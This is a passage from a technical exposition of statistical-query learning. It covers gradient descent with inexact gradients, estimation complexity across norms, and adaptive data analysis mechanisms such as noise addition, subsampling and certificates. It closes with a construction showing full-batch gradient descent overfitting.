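**Step 3: averaging over the steps.** Adding the inequalities for all T steps cancels every squared distance except the first and the last. The first is at most R², and dropping the last only weakens the bound. The total excess loss is therefore at most R²/(2η) + TηL²/2 + 2RβT, and dividing by T bounds the average excess loss. By convexity, the loss at the average point θ̄ is no larger than the average of the losses F(θₜ), so the same bound holds at θ̄.

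The step size η = R/(L√T) makes the first two terms equal, and the bound becomes

F(θ̄) − F(θ*) ≤ LR/√T + 2Rβ.

For L = R = 1 and a target of ε = 0.1, the learner can allow 0.05 for each part. It then needs T = 400 steps of size 0.05 and gradients accurate to β = 0.025.

### Why the errors do not accumulate

The errors over 400 steps add 400 times 2Rβ to the sum, and dividing the sum by 400 reduces their contribution to 2Rβ. Taking more steps shrinks the first part of the bound but does not change the error term.

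The parameters themselves can still drift. If every estimate errs by 0.025 in the same direction, 400 steps of size 0.05 can shift θ by 0.5, which is half the radius of the permitted region. The proof still holds because it doesn't require the learner to stay near the path that exact gradients would have produced. Each inequality applies at whatever θₜ the learner has reached. If θₜ has drifted to a point where the excess loss is above 2Rβ, step 2 shows that gₜ·(θₜ − θ*) is positive despite the error. The update therefore has a component towards θ*, although a step that is too long can overshoot it.

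The term proportional to β is unavoidable. Suppose the expected loss falls with a constant slope of 0.02 in one direction, and β is 0.025. The oracle may then return a gradient of zero every time, in which case the learner stays at its starting point and its excess loss remains 0.02R however many steps it takes.

The proof uses convexity twice, for the tangent plane in step 2 and for the average point in step 3. A non-convex loss can have a flat region far above the minimum where the gradient is shorter than β, and an inexact gradient may then fail to lead the learner out of that region. The Lipschitz assumption limits the length of gₜ, and so limits how far a single step can move in a wrong direction.

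The proof makes no assumption about the pattern of the errors, whereas SGD relies on the gradient error being zero on average. This holds, whatever happened in earlier steps, if SGD uses a fresh random example at every step. The second product in step 2 then has expectation zero, and the 2Rβ term disappears from the expected loss. Livni uses this contrast to point out that accurate gradients are sufficient for optimisation but not necessary.

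### Estimating one coordinate at a time

The learner still has to turn β into a tolerance. With a separate query for each coordinate, the gradient error can reach √d·Lτ, so for L = 1 the learner needs

τ = β/√d.

For d = 10,000 and β = 0.05, this gives τ = 0.05/100 = 0.0005 and an estimation complexity of 1/0.0005², which is 4,000,000.

Averaging an ordinary sample takes far fewer examples. Let w₁, …, wₙ be independent random vectors of length at most 1 with mean μ. The expected squared distance from their average to μ is 1/n times that from a single vector to μ, so it is at most 1/n in any dimension. An average over 400 examples therefore has a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05, while the query scheme needs d = 10,000 times as many examples.

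The difference arises because the squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so if the sampling error is large in some coordinates, it has to be small in others. STAT, by contrast, allows an error of τ in all 10,000 coordinates at once. Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala remove the factor d, here as in the Perceptron, by changing the coordinates in which the learner asks its queries.

### Spreading a vector over many coordinates

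If a gradient of length 1 spreads evenly over 10,000 coordinates, each coordinate has size 0.01. The learner could multiply each coordinate by 100 before making the query and divide the answer by 100, which would also divide the oracle's error by 100. But another example's gradient may have all its length in a single coordinate, and multiplying that coordinate by 100 would put it far outside [−1, 1].

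A random rotation makes it unlikely that a few coordinates hold most of a gradient's length. The learner draws a random orthogonal matrix U, which rotates every vector without changing its length. For a gradient w, it computes Uw, clips each coordinate to a range [−a, a] and divides by a. It queries these d functions, multiplies the answers by a and rotates the result back. Apart from the effect of clipping, each rotated coordinate has an error of at most aτ, so the whole vector has an error of at most √d·aτ.

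Clipping removes very little. Feldman and colleagues show that for any fixed vector of length 1, the part it removes has an expected squared length of at most

4 exp(−da²/2).

The range a can therefore shrink in proportion to 1/√d, which removes the factor √d from the error. For β = 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.05, their formulas give a range of about 0.0485 when d = 10,000, and a tolerance of about 0.0052. The estimation complexity is about 37,600, which is a hundredth of the original figure but still well above 400. It would be the same for a million dimensions. In general, the method's estimation complexity is of order log(1/β)/β².

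The logarithm comes from the unlucky cases. No fixed basis can spread out every vector, since a vector that lies along one of the basis directions has all its length in one coordinate. Kashin's representation avoids this by replacing the d basis vectors with 2d suitably chosen vectors uⱼ. Any w can then be written as a sum Σ aⱼuⱼ in many ways, and in at least one of them every |aⱼ| is at most C/√(2d) times the length of w, where the constant C does not depend on d.

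The learner computes such coefficients inside the query function, so its queries are

φⱼ(w) = √(2d)·aⱼ(w)/C,

which lie in [−1, 1]. With tolerance β/C, each average coefficient has an error of at most β/√(2d) after rescaling. The vectors uⱼ also have the property that a sum Σ cⱼuⱼ is never longer than √(Σ cⱼ²), so the total error is at most β. The average coefficients give the average gradient because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

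This takes 2d queries instead of d, and the estimation complexity in the example is 400C², which equals, up to the constant, the number of examples that an ordinary average needs. Feldman and colleagues prove that no query method can do better than order 1/β².

Another solution is to use VSTAT instead of STAT, with Feldman's method for functions with a large range. The method's error scales with the standard deviation. If the gradients have length at most 1, the squared standard deviations of the coordinates sum to at most 1, just as they do for a sample average. The learner needs no rotation, and the estimation complexity is of order (log(1/β)/β)².

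### Smooth and strongly convex losses

Two further properties of the expected loss can make optimisation faster. A loss is smooth if moving θ by a distance r changes the gradient by at most L₁r. It is strongly convex if it lies above each tangent plane by at least κr²/2 at distance r from the point of contact.

For each case, Feldman and colleagues use a method that tolerates inexact gradients. For non-smooth losses they use mirror descent, which in the Euclidean norm is the projected gradient descent used in the proof above. The table lists their bounds without constants. The last two columns evaluate the bounds at L = R = L₁ = 1, κ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, using natural logarithms.

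| Expected loss | Method | Query complexity | Estimation complexity | Queries in the example | Estimation complexity in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smooth | Mirror descent | d(LR/ε)² | (LR/ε)² | 100d | 100 |
| Smooth | Nesterov's accelerated method | d√(L₁R²/ε) | (LR/ε)² | 3.2d | 100 |
| Strongly convex, non-smooth | Dual gradient method | d·L²/(εκ)·log(LR/ε) | L²/(εκ) | 46d | 20 |
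| Strongly convex, smooth | Dual gradient method | d·(L₁/κ)·log(L₁R/ε) | L²/(εκ) | 4.6d | 20 |

The constants omitted from the table are large. For the non-smooth case, the proof above required 400 steps and β = 0.025. With Kashin's representation, this means 800d queries and an estimation complexity of 1,600C², compared with 100d and 100 in the table. For d = 10,000, that is 8 million queries. Estimating each coordinate separately would halve the number of queries but raise the estimation complexity to 16 million.

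Smoothness reduces the number of queries by a factor of about 30 in the example and leaves the estimation complexity unchanged. Nesterov's method combines earlier points to make faster progress, so the part of the bound that depends on the number of steps, T, falls like 1/T² instead of 1/√T, but the part that depends on the gradient error doesn't shrink as T grows. A linear loss shows why no method could do better. Its gradient is the same everywhere, which makes it as smooth as a function can be, but a learner still needs an accurate estimate of that gradient to know which direction to move.

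Strong convexity does reduce the required precision, as a small change to step 2 of the proof shows. Let r be the distance from θₜ to θ*. The graph of F now lies above the tangent plane by κr²/2 at θ*, which improves the bound by that amount. The gradient error costs at most βr, so the net cost is at most

βr − κr²/2 ≤ β²/(2κ),

where the right-hand side is the largest value the left can take for any r. The cost was 2Rβ before. With κ = 0.5, R = 1 and β = 0.1, it falls from 0.2 to 0.01. To keep it below ε, the learner needs β of order √(κε), and the radius R no longer matters. An error in the gradient does most harm when θₜ is far from the minimum, which is also where the curvature helps most.

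Only the expected loss has to be smooth or strongly convex. This matters for linear regression with squared error, where the loss on a single example (x, y) curves only in the direction of x, but the average over many examples may curve in every direction.

Faster methods can be more sensitive to errors here, as they were for power iteration. An accelerated method for strongly convex losses needs more accurate gradients as κ/L₁ gets smaller, so Feldman and colleagues chose the slower dual gradient method. Its estimation complexity for regularised linear regression has the same order as the best sample size they found in the literature.

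### Other norms

Other norms sometimes suit the parameters and gradients better than the Euclidean norm. Suppose the hospital limits the sum of the absolute values of the weights to R, a common way to favour predictors that use few features. If every entry of a record lies between −1 and 1, so does each coordinate of the logistic gradient, but the gradient's Euclidean length may be as large as √d.

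In step 2, an inexact gradient adds an error term equal to the inner product of the gradient error and θₜ − θ*. This term is at most the largest coordinate error, τL, times the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of θₜ − θ*, which is at most 2R. A tolerance of ε/(4LR) therefore keeps the term to at most ε/2, even if the learner queries one coordinate at a time. For L = R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the tolerance is 0.025 and the estimation complexity is 1,600 in any dimension.

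Step 1 has to change because it relies on Euclidean distance. Mirror descent replaces the squared distance with another measure that suits the chosen norm, and the rest of the argument needs few changes. When the sum of absolute weights is bounded, this change multiplies the number of steps by about log d.

Feldman and colleagues work out the whole family of ℓₚ norms, where the length of θ is (Σ|θⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p). The Euclidean norm has p = 2 and the sum of absolute values has p = 1. The matching norm for gradients is ℓ_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For p between 1 and 2, the estimation complexity stays at about (LR/ε)², up to factors of log d. For larger p it rises. With L = R = 1, estimating a gradient to the required accuracy then takes about

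min{ d^(1 − 2/p)/ε², 1/εᵖ },

again up to logarithms. For p = 4, d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, both expressions equal 10,000. When the learner limits only the largest weight, which corresponds to p = ∞, the cost is d/ε², or a million. The queries are not to blame, because learners with ordinary random examples face the same increase.

A tolerance of order ε/√d is enough to estimate the expected gradient for any convex set of parameters, provided that each gradient's inner product with every permitted θ is at most 1 in absolute value. The method fits an ellipsoid around the set of possible gradients and treats it as a stretched Euclidean ball. The fit may be loose by a factor of √d, which is why the tolerance contains a factor of 1/√d. Computing the ellipsoid can be hard.

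For some norms, queries do worse than samples. Feldman, Guzmán and Vempala report in the 2021 journal version of their paper that a follow-up study determined the estimation complexity for Schatten norms, a family of matrix norms that includes the spectral norm (the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector). The complexity grows polynomially with d for every Schatten norm except the one that corresponds to Euclidean length, even though the geometry of some of these norms guarantees that a sample of nearly dimension-free size is enough.

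### When only the range of the loss is known

All these bounds grow with L and R. If the loss is very steep somewhere or the permitted region is very large, LR may be enormous even though the loss stays within a modest range. Feldman and colleagues show that about d² log(B/ε) queries with a tolerance of order ε/(Bd) are enough when the learner knows only that |ℓ(θ, z)| ≤ B for every permitted θ and every example z. Ignoring constants, the estimation complexity for d = 20, B = 1, LR = 1,000 and ε = 0.1 is about 40,000, compared with 100 million for gradient descent.

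Their algorithm is a version of the centre-of-gravity method from 1965. The learner maintains a convex region that contains a near-optimal point. At each step, it estimates the gradient at the region's centre of gravity and discards the part of the region where the estimate indicates that the loss increases. Any cut through the centre of gravity removes at least 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the volume. Reaching a small error therefore takes a number of steps proportional to d log(B/ε), and each step takes 2d queries.

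Here, a bound on the loss's range replaces the Lipschitz assumption. Around the centre of gravity, the learner places an ellipsoid that fits inside the region and would contain the region if enlarged by a factor of about d. If a convex loss changes by at most 2B over the region, its tangent plane at the centre can rise by at most 2B within the ellipsoid. This bounds the gradient in the ellipsoid's own norm, so the learner can estimate it with the Euclidean method. The estimate must be accurate enough for the whole region, which is up to d times as wide as the ellipsoid, so the tolerance must be smaller by a factor of d. Finding the exact centre of gravity is computationally intractable in general, so the practical version estimates it from random points in the region.

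A tolerance of ε/d may be stricter than necessary. The known lower bound, which already holds for linear losses, requires a tolerance of only about ε/√d. With d = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and B = 1, a tolerance of ε/d is 0.00001, with an estimation complexity of 10 billion, while ε/√d is 0.001, with an estimation complexity of 1 million. Feldman and colleagues still described this gap as an open problem in 2021.

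The same gap appeared in a related model where the learner receives approximate values of F but no gradients. Feldman and colleagues also give an algorithm for this case that needs values accurate to ε/d. It walks randomly through the permitted region, favouring points with low loss. The probability of visiting θ is proportional to exp(−αF(θ)), with α of order d/ε, so an error of ε/d in F changes this probability by at most a constant factor.

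*Algorithms and Matching Lower Bounds for Approximately-Convex Optimization* (Risteski and Li, 2016) strengthens the known lower bounds for this version and gives an algorithm that matches them for a large class of convex sets. One of the paper's NIPS (2016) reviewers describes the setting as functions close to a convex function with Lipschitz constant 1. The result does not close the gap for statistical queries, because a learner with access to STAT can query gradients as well as values. For a linear loss on the unit Euclidean ball, value access needs an accuracy of about ε/√d, while gradient queries need only a tolerance of order ε.

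### From estimation complexity to sample size

Estimation complexity covers only one query, so none of these figures is the total number of patients whose records the hospital needs. If the loss is linear, the gradient is the same at every θ, so the learner can write down all its queries in advance, and answering m of them takes about log m times as many examples as answering one. For other losses the queries are adaptive, and Feldman and colleagues caution that the sample size is no longer easy to determine.

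Using new examples at every step is safe but wasteful. With L = R = 1 and ε = 0.1, an average gradient with a root-mean-square error of 0.025 takes 1,600 examples, so 400 steps take 640,000. In general, the total grows like 1/ε⁴. SGD does not need accurate gradients, and with one new example per step it reaches the same expected loss after only 100 examples, since its bound is LR/√T without the error term.

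Livni asks whether a cleverer use of the sample could provide accurate gradients with about 1/ε² examples, as many as SGD needs. If the learner may choose its queries maliciously, at least on the order of 1/ε³ examples are necessary. For gradient descent itself, Livni proves a lower bound of about 1/ε^2.5, but only under additional assumptions about how the respondent uses the sample. The exact number remains unknown.

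## Answering the queries from one finite sample

In practice a learner has n examples rather than an oracle, and a program called a mechanism must use them to produce answers within τ of the population averages. The number of examples needed for k queries depends mostly on whether the learner chooses its queries based on earlier answers, a setting known as adaptive data analysis. For example, suppose the learner asks 10,000 queries with τ = 0.05, and the allowed chance that one or more answers miss their tolerance is 5 per cent. About 10,000 examples are enough if the learner fixes its queries in advance, but if it chooses them adaptively and the mechanism uses new examples for each query, it needs about 100 million.

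### Queries fixed in advance

If the learner writes down all its queries before it draws the sample, the mechanism can simply return sample averages. By Hoeffding's inequality, one average misses its tolerance with probability at most 2 exp(−nτ²/2). The probability that at least one of k averages misses is at most k times as large, a step that statisticians call the union bound. Setting the result equal to δ gives

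n ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ)/τ².

The 10,000 queries need about 10,300 examples, compared with about 2,950 for a single query. Ten million queries would need only about 15,800.

Kearns used the same argument for some adaptive learners. He made the sample large enough to be accurate simultaneously for every query the learner could ever ask, so the learner may choose freely among them. For example, the binary search for a median stay between 0 and 63 days can only use 63 thresholds, so about 6,300 examples are enough for every path the search might take.

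For an infinite set of yes-or-no queries, Kearns replaces the logarithm of the number of queries with the set's VC dimension, the largest number of examples on which the queries can produce every possible pattern of answers. Threshold queries on a single number have VC dimension 1, because no query of the form "is it at least a?" gives yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger. For VC dimension v, the required sample size is of order v ln(1/δ)/τ². Linear classifiers on 2,500 features have a VC dimension of about 2,500, so a learner that might ask for the accuracy of any of them needs on the order of a million examples at τ = 0.05.

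### New examples for each query

A mechanism can also answer each query from a new batch of examples. Each query can then depend on all earlier answers, because those answers were computed without the new batch. To keep the total failure probability at 5 per cent, each batch needs 10,300 examples, the same number as before, so 10,000 queries need about 103 million examples.

Many learners can use the same sample to answer several queries. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) calls a sequence of queries r-round adaptive if it splits into r groups and no query depends on answers from its own group. One new sample per round is enough, so 100 rounds of 100 queries need about a million examples. Kearns reused samples this way in his version of Haussler's conjunction learner. The elimination queries all share one sample, but each later pick depends on the conditions already chosen,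 so he draws a new sample for every pick.

### A vote that fits pure noise

An example shows what goes wrong if the mechanism keeps returning averages from the same sample. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 patients and adds 2,500 features to each record, all independent coin flips with values +1 and −1. The label y is also a coin flip, so nothing can predict it. The learner queries the correlation of each feature with the label, φⱼ(x, y) = yxⱼ, whose population average is 0. It then builds a classifier in which every feature votes, weighted +1 or −1 to match the sign of its observed correlation.

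Let uᵢⱼ = yᵢxᵢⱼ, which is a fair coin flip for every patient i and feature j. The observed correlation cⱼ is the average of uᵢⱼ over the patients, and sⱼ is its sign. The vote is right about patient i if Σⱼ sⱼuᵢⱼ is positive. We can calculate how often this happens:

1. Averaged over the patients in the sample, sⱼuᵢⱼ equals |cⱼ|. Since cⱼ is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n = 0.01, the expected value of |cⱼ| is √(2/(πn)), or about 0.008.
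2. The sum over 2,500 features therefore has a mean of about 2,500 × 0.008 = 20.
3. Its standard deviation is about √2,500 = 50.
4. A normal variable with mean 20 and standard deviation 50 is positive with probability of about 0.65.

The vote therefore appears to be right for about 65 per cent of the patients in the sample. For a new patient, the signs sⱼ are unrelated to the record or the label, so the vote is right 50 per cent of the time.

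The accuracy check is itself a statistical query. If f(x) is the vote's prediction, the learner submits yf(x), which averages about 0.31 on the sample and 0 in the population. This error is about six times the tolerance of 0.05, although, by the union bound, all 2,500 earlier answers were within the tolerance with probability above 95 per cent. Each feature's sample correlation was slightly wrong by chance, and the learner used the answers to choose a query in which these errors add up rather than cancel.

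*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack of this kind that uses on the order of τ²n random queries. In the voting example, about 60 features are enough to push the last answer outside a tolerance of 0.05. Plain averages from a reused sample are therefore guaranteed to stay within τ for an arbitrary learner only if n is at least of order k/τ², which is no better than using new examples for every query.

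### Why private answers generalise

Each patient shifts each correlation by 1/n in the direction of that patient's own value, and the vote adds up 2,500 of these shifts. In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and five colleagues showed that adding random noise to the answers can hide these shifts. Their argument used differential privacy, a condition that computer scientists had developed to protect the privacy of people in databases.

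A randomised algorithm M is (α, γ)-differentially private if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example and any set R of possible outputs,

Pr[M(S) ∈ R] ≤ e^α · Pr[M(S′) ∈ R] + γ.

Most papers write ε for α and δ for γ. If α = 0.05 and γ is negligible, an output with probability 0.20 on one sample has probability at most about 0.21 on a sample with one patient replaced.

Now suppose M reads the sample and outputs a query φ with values in [0, 1]. Bassily and colleagues show that the query's sample average must be close to its population average:

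1. Take one patient zᵢ from S, and form S′ by replacing zᵢ with a new patient from the population.
2. For any threshold u, the queries with φ(zᵢ) > u form a set of possible outputs. By privacy, M outputs a member of this set on S with at most e^α times the probability on S′, plus γ. Integrating over u from 0 to 1 gives the same relation for the expected value of φ(zᵢ).
3. When M runs on S′, it never sees zᵢ. For the query it outputs then, zᵢ is just another random patient, so the expected value of φ(zᵢ) equals the expected population average.
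4. Averaging over all i, the expected sample average is at most e^α times the expected population average, plus γ. Since φ is at most 1, the excess is at most e^α − 1 + γ.

The same argument limits how far the sample average can fall below the population average. For α = 0.05 and negligible γ, the expected gap is at most about 0.051. The bound holds however M chooses φ, even if M is designed to overfit.

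A learner that sees only private answers cannot make them less private by computing with them, so its next query is as private as the answers were. But privacy weakens as answers accumulate. If each answer is private with parameter α₀, k of them together have a parameter of about α₀√k, up to a logarithmic factor. The parameter grows as √k rather than k because some noisy answers make S look more likely and others make S′ look more likely, so their evidence partly cancels.

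The four steps only bound an expectation. To get a guarantee that holds for all k answers with high probability, Bassily and colleagues imagine a monitor that runs the whole exchange on many independent samples and outputs the query with the worst error. The monitor is also private, so the bound on the expected gap applies to the query it outputs. If large errors were not rare, that query would usually have a large error, which would contradict the bound.

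How much noise does this take? Replacing one patient moves a sample average by at most 2/n, and noise of order 1/(nα₀) hides the change. For the whole exchange to have parameter α, each answer needs α₀ = α/√k, so the noise has size √k/(nα). The proof requires α to be of order τ, and the noise itself must stay below τ. Together these conditions give √k/(nτ) ≤ τ, or

n ≥ √k/τ²,

ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10,000 queries at τ = 0.05 this is 40,000. The original bound of Dwork and colleagues was √k/τ^2.5, or about 180,000.

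In the voting example, with 100,000 patients and 10,000 random features, the vote's accuracy query averages 0.20 on the sample if the mechanism returns plain averages. Adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every correlation lowers this to 0.06, while still leaving all 10,000 correlations within 0.05 of the truth with about 98 per cent probability. Doubling the number of patients reduces the 0.20 to 0.14 and the 0.06 to 0.03. The overfitting scales as √(k/n) without noise and as √k/n with noise of a fixed size, so the noisy mechanism needs fewer patients to answer the same number of queries.

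The constants in the general guarantee are much less encouraging. *Sampling Without Compromising Accuracy in Adaptive Data Analysis* uses a version of the theorem with explicit constants, in which α has to be τ/64 for queries with values in [0, 1]. For 10,000 queries with values in [−1, 1] and τ = 0.05, this version requires about 14 billion examples with Laplace noise, compared with 103 million for new batches. It needs fewer examples than new batches only above roughly 100 million queries. These constants come from a worst-case proof, and the voting example suggests that they overstate the danger, but a learner that wants a guarantee for a few thousand queries may still need fewer examples if it uses new batches.

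The same paper shows how to compute noisy answers faster. For each query, the mechanism averages over a random subsample of order log(k)/τ² examples and adds noise. Sampling strengthens the answer's privacy because any particular patient is unlikely to be in the subsample. The mechanism needs no more data overall, and in the standard case it reads about 11,000 examples per query, however large the full sample is.

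### Random subsamples with short answers

Random sampling can replace the noise. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2024) studies queries that draw w random examples from the sample and return one of r possible outputs. A learner can ask T such queries adaptively with little bias if the sample size n is at least of order w√(Tr), where little bias means that the outputs have nearly the same distribution as if the w examples had come from the population.

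The proof shows that the outputs of T queries reveal at most 4Tw(r − 1)/n nats of information about the sample, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. A yes-or-no question about one random patient out of 10,000 therefore reveals at most 0.0004 nats. The amount is so small because the learner does not know which patient the answer describes. By contrast, the sign of a full sample average, which the vote used, can reveal one bit, or 0.69 nats.

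For a query φ with values in [0, 1], Blanc's mechanism for ordinary statistical queries repeatedly draws a random patient z from the sample, records a 1 with probability φ(z) and a 0 otherwise, and returns the average of these bits. Suppose it uses 5,000 bits for each of 10,000 queries on a sample of 200,000 patients. The bits then reveal at most 1,000 nats in total about the sample. A standard inequality bounds the expected bias of the next query by √(I/(2n)), where I is the information in nats, which is 0.05 here. In general, the mechanism needs on the order of √k/τ² examples, as adding noise does, and its error shrinks with the variance of the query, much as VSTAT's does.

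Differential privacy cannot explain why Blanc's theorem covers about n² queries. If exactly one patient in the sample satisfies a yes-or-no query, a random draw from the sample returns "yes" with probability 1/n, and replacing that patient with one who does not satisfy the query reduces the probability to zero. The definition of differential privacy then requires γ to be at least 1/n, and a guarantee that weak covers only about n queries. Blanc's theorem uses a measure of stability that averages over the patients who might be removed. Removing the one patient who satisfies the query has a large effect, but that patient is only one of n, so the effect adds little to the average.

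Blanc points out that SGD already works on random subsamples, but the theorem covers only heavily rounded versions of it. The bound grows with r, the number of possible outputs per query, and ordinary SGD uses all coordinates of the batch gradient at close to full precision. Even if one batch produces only the signs of 100 coordinates, r is 2¹⁰⁰ and the bound is useless. A learner could instead draw a new batch of 32 for each coordinate and keep only that coordinate's sign. Over 10,000 steps, it would make a million queries with r = 2 and need a sample of order 32 × √2,000,000, or about 45,000.

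### How many examples adaptive queries must cost

If secure encryption is possible, no polynomial-time mechanism can improve on the factor √k for every learner and every distribution. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) gave the first result of this kind, showing under this assumption that no such mechanism can answer about n³ adaptive queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to about n² queries, which matches the number that can be answered by adding noise.

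The attack uses encryption because a mechanism might otherwise exploit a query's values outside the sample. Each example contains its own secret key, and the learner submits a list of encrypted values, one for each possible example. The mechanism can decrypt only the values for examples in its sample. Its answers gradually reveal which examples those are, and the learner can then construct a query whose average on the sample is far from its true expectation.

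A mechanism with unlimited computing time could break the encryption, so the lower bound for such mechanisms also depends on |X|, the number of possible records. They need at least on the order of min{√k, √log|X|}/τ examples. |X| matters because a mechanism with enough time can keep an estimate of the whole distribution, answer queries from it, and correct it only when a query reveals an error. This method, private multiplicative weights, needs about √log|X| · log k/τ³ examples according to Bassily and colleagues, so the number of examples grows only logarithmically with k. But its running time grows with |X|. A computer can handle the roughly 2 billion different records that thirty yes-or-no conditions and a label allow, but a hundred conditions allow too many for the method to be practical.

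These lower bounds concern a learner that knows the distribution and chooses its queries to make the mechanism fail. Gradient descent does not choose its queries for this purpose, so it may need fewer examples.

The noise is also necessary, at least in theory. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that a learner with unlimited computing power can defeat any deterministic mechanism using about n log n queries, compared with about n² for a randomised one. In the simplest version of their attack, the learner lists all samples consistent with the answers so far. It then looks for a query that the mechanism would answer clearly differently for different samples on the list, so that any answer rules out a constant fraction of them. A mechanism with b random bits fails after about n log n + b queries. Against learners with limited computing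 power, however, a deterministic mechanism can extract a few random bits from the sample and stretch them with a cryptographic generator, which again lets it answer about n² queries.

### A smaller cost for accuracy

The noise method requires √k/τ² examples, but the lower bound is only √k/τ + 1/τ² when the set of possible records is large. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap up to logarithmic factors, with a proof verified in the proof-checking language Lean.

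Adding noise requires on the order of √k/τ² examples because its analysis keeps every sample average close to the true expectation, which forces the privacy parameter α down to order τ. The new mechanism allows α to be nearly constant. Plain sample averages may then be wrong by more than τ, but Gribelyuk and colleagues prove that some set of nearly equal weights on the examples makes the weighted averages accurate for every query asked. These weights are not known in advance, so the mechanism has to learn them.

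The mechanism does this by comparing answers from separate blocks of examples. If a weighted average from one block is too low, the mechanism increases the weight of examples on which the query is large. Each correction brings the weights measurably closer to the good ones, so only about 1/τ² corrections can occur, however many queries the learner asks. The block that checks the answers also needs protection from overfitting, and protecting a single checking block would take about 1/τ³ examples. The mechanism therefore uses a stack of about log(1/τ) blocks, each checking the one below. Higher blocks make fewer corrections, so they can have stronger privacy without needing more examples.

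The table compares the methods without constants and logarithms.

| Method | Order of the sample size | For k = 10,000 and τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, queries fixed in advance | 1/τ² | 400 |
| New examples for each query | k/τ² | 4 million |
| One sample, adaptive queries, plain averages | k/τ² | 4 million |
| One sample with noise or random subsampling | √k/τ² | 40,000 |
| Weighted blocks (Gribelyuk and colleagues) | √k/τ + 1/τ² | 2,400 |

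Including constants and logarithms raises the first two figures by a factor of about 26, to the 10,300 and 103 million calculated earlier. The theorem also multiplies the 2,400 by an unspecified power of ln(2k/(τδ)). This logarithm is about 16 here, so the first power alone would raise the 2,400 to about 38,000. The 2,400 is therefore not evidence that adaptive queries need fewer samples than fixed ones.

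### Cheaper special cases and certificates

A learner whose queries resemble one another may need fewer examples. *Private Online Release of Adaptive Linear Queries* (2026) replaces √k in the noise bound with the γ₂ norm of the set of queries, which measures the set's structure and is never larger than √k. For 10,000 queries, √k is 100. If the norm were 10, the figure of 40,000 would fall to 4,000.

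Partial knowledge of the distribution can make the dependence on k logarithmic without an impractical running time. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) assumes that the mechanism can generate records from a known distribution, and that no record is more than 1/λ times as likely in the real data as under that distribution. This holds with λ = 1/2 if the hospital can simulate patient records realistically and only the rule behind the labels is unknown. The mechanism answers from a sketch that it updates at most about 1/(λτ²) times. The short list of updates determines every query the learner asks, so a union bound over all possible lists covers the adaptive queries.

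Huh's mechanism needs on the order of log(k/τ)/(λτ⁴) examples to answer k queries with tolerance τ. For 10,000 queries at τ = 0.05, this is about 4 million examples, ignoring constant factors, which is a hundred times as many as adding noise requires. Huh's mechanism needs fewer examples than adding noise only at around 100 million queries or more.

All these mechanisms also need independent examples. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) studies correlated data and gives an extreme case in which the sample is all zeros or all ones, each with probability one half. The true average is then 0.5, but the sample average is always 0 or 1. Hospital data can have a milder form of this problem if, for instance, most of the patients arrived during the same epidemic.

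Checking adaptive answers takes far fewer samples than producing them. In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, Ngo and Kim let one party run a deterministic query algorithm and publish a certificate containing the result and all the queries and answers. Another party, such as a hospital with its own patients, can rerun the algorithm on the published answers to confirm that it asks the same queries. Because the queries are now fixed, the hospital can check all k answers on a single sample of order log(k)/τ². For 10,000 queries this takes about 10,000 patients, and the certificate is a few kilobytes long.

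If the check succeeds, the result is valid for the second hospital's patients even if the first hospital's data came from a different population or its staff cheated. Randomised algorithms are harder to certify, because a dishonest party could pick the random choices that suit it. Ngo and Kim handle algorithms that draw new random numbers only a few times during a run. The difficulty grows quickly with the number of draws, and SGD draws new random numbers at every step.

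## What happens when gradient descent reuses its training sample

Each step of full-batch GD calls for the population gradient at the current parameters but uses the empirical gradient, averaged over the same n examples as at every earlier step. In the terms of adaptive data analysis, GD makes adaptive queries, and a mechanism answers them with plain averages over a reused sample. The voting example showed that this can be unsafe when the learner combines the answers in a way that makes their errors add up. Reuse is sometimes unsafe for GD on convex Lipschitz losses too, even though GD follows a fixed rule with a different aim.

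In the calculations below, the loss has L = 1 and the parameters stay within distance R = 1 of the starting point θ = 0.

### A loss on which gradient descent overfits

Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, constructed a convex Lipschitz loss on which GD fits the sample and fails on new data. Each example z consists of d independent coin flips, z(1) to z(d), with values 0 and 1. A coordinate j is called bad if z(j) happens to be 0 in every example of the sample. Slightly simplified, the loss is

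ℓ(θ, z) = √(Σ z(j)·h(θⱼ)²) + γ v_z·θ + max{0, θ₁, …, θ_d}.

Here h(θⱼ) is almost equal to θⱼ if θⱼ is clearly negative, and 0 otherwise. The number γ is tiny, and the vector v_z has the entry −1/(2n) where z(j) = 0 and 1 where z(j) = 1. Averaged over the sample, the j-th entry of v_z is negative only if j is bad. GD then proceeds as follows:

1. At θ = 0, only the middle term has a gradient. The first step raises every bad coordinate by a tiny amount and lowers all the others by a tiny amount.
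2. The largest coordinate is now a bad one, just above zero. The last term has slope 1 in that coordinate however small the excess is, so the next step lowers it by the full step size, to about −η.
3. Another bad coordinate is now the largest, and GD lowers it by η too. This continues until about T bad coordinates are near −η.
4. The square root stays at zero for every training example, because z(j) = 0 wherever θⱼ is clearly negative. A new example has z(j) = 1 in about half of these places.

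Suppose there are 10 examples and 102,400 coordinates. Each coordinate is bad with probability 1/1,024, so about 100 are bad. After T = 100 steps with the standard step size η = 1/√T = 0.1, the average of GD's points has almost zero training loss but a loss of about 0.4 on a new example. The starting point had zero loss on both.

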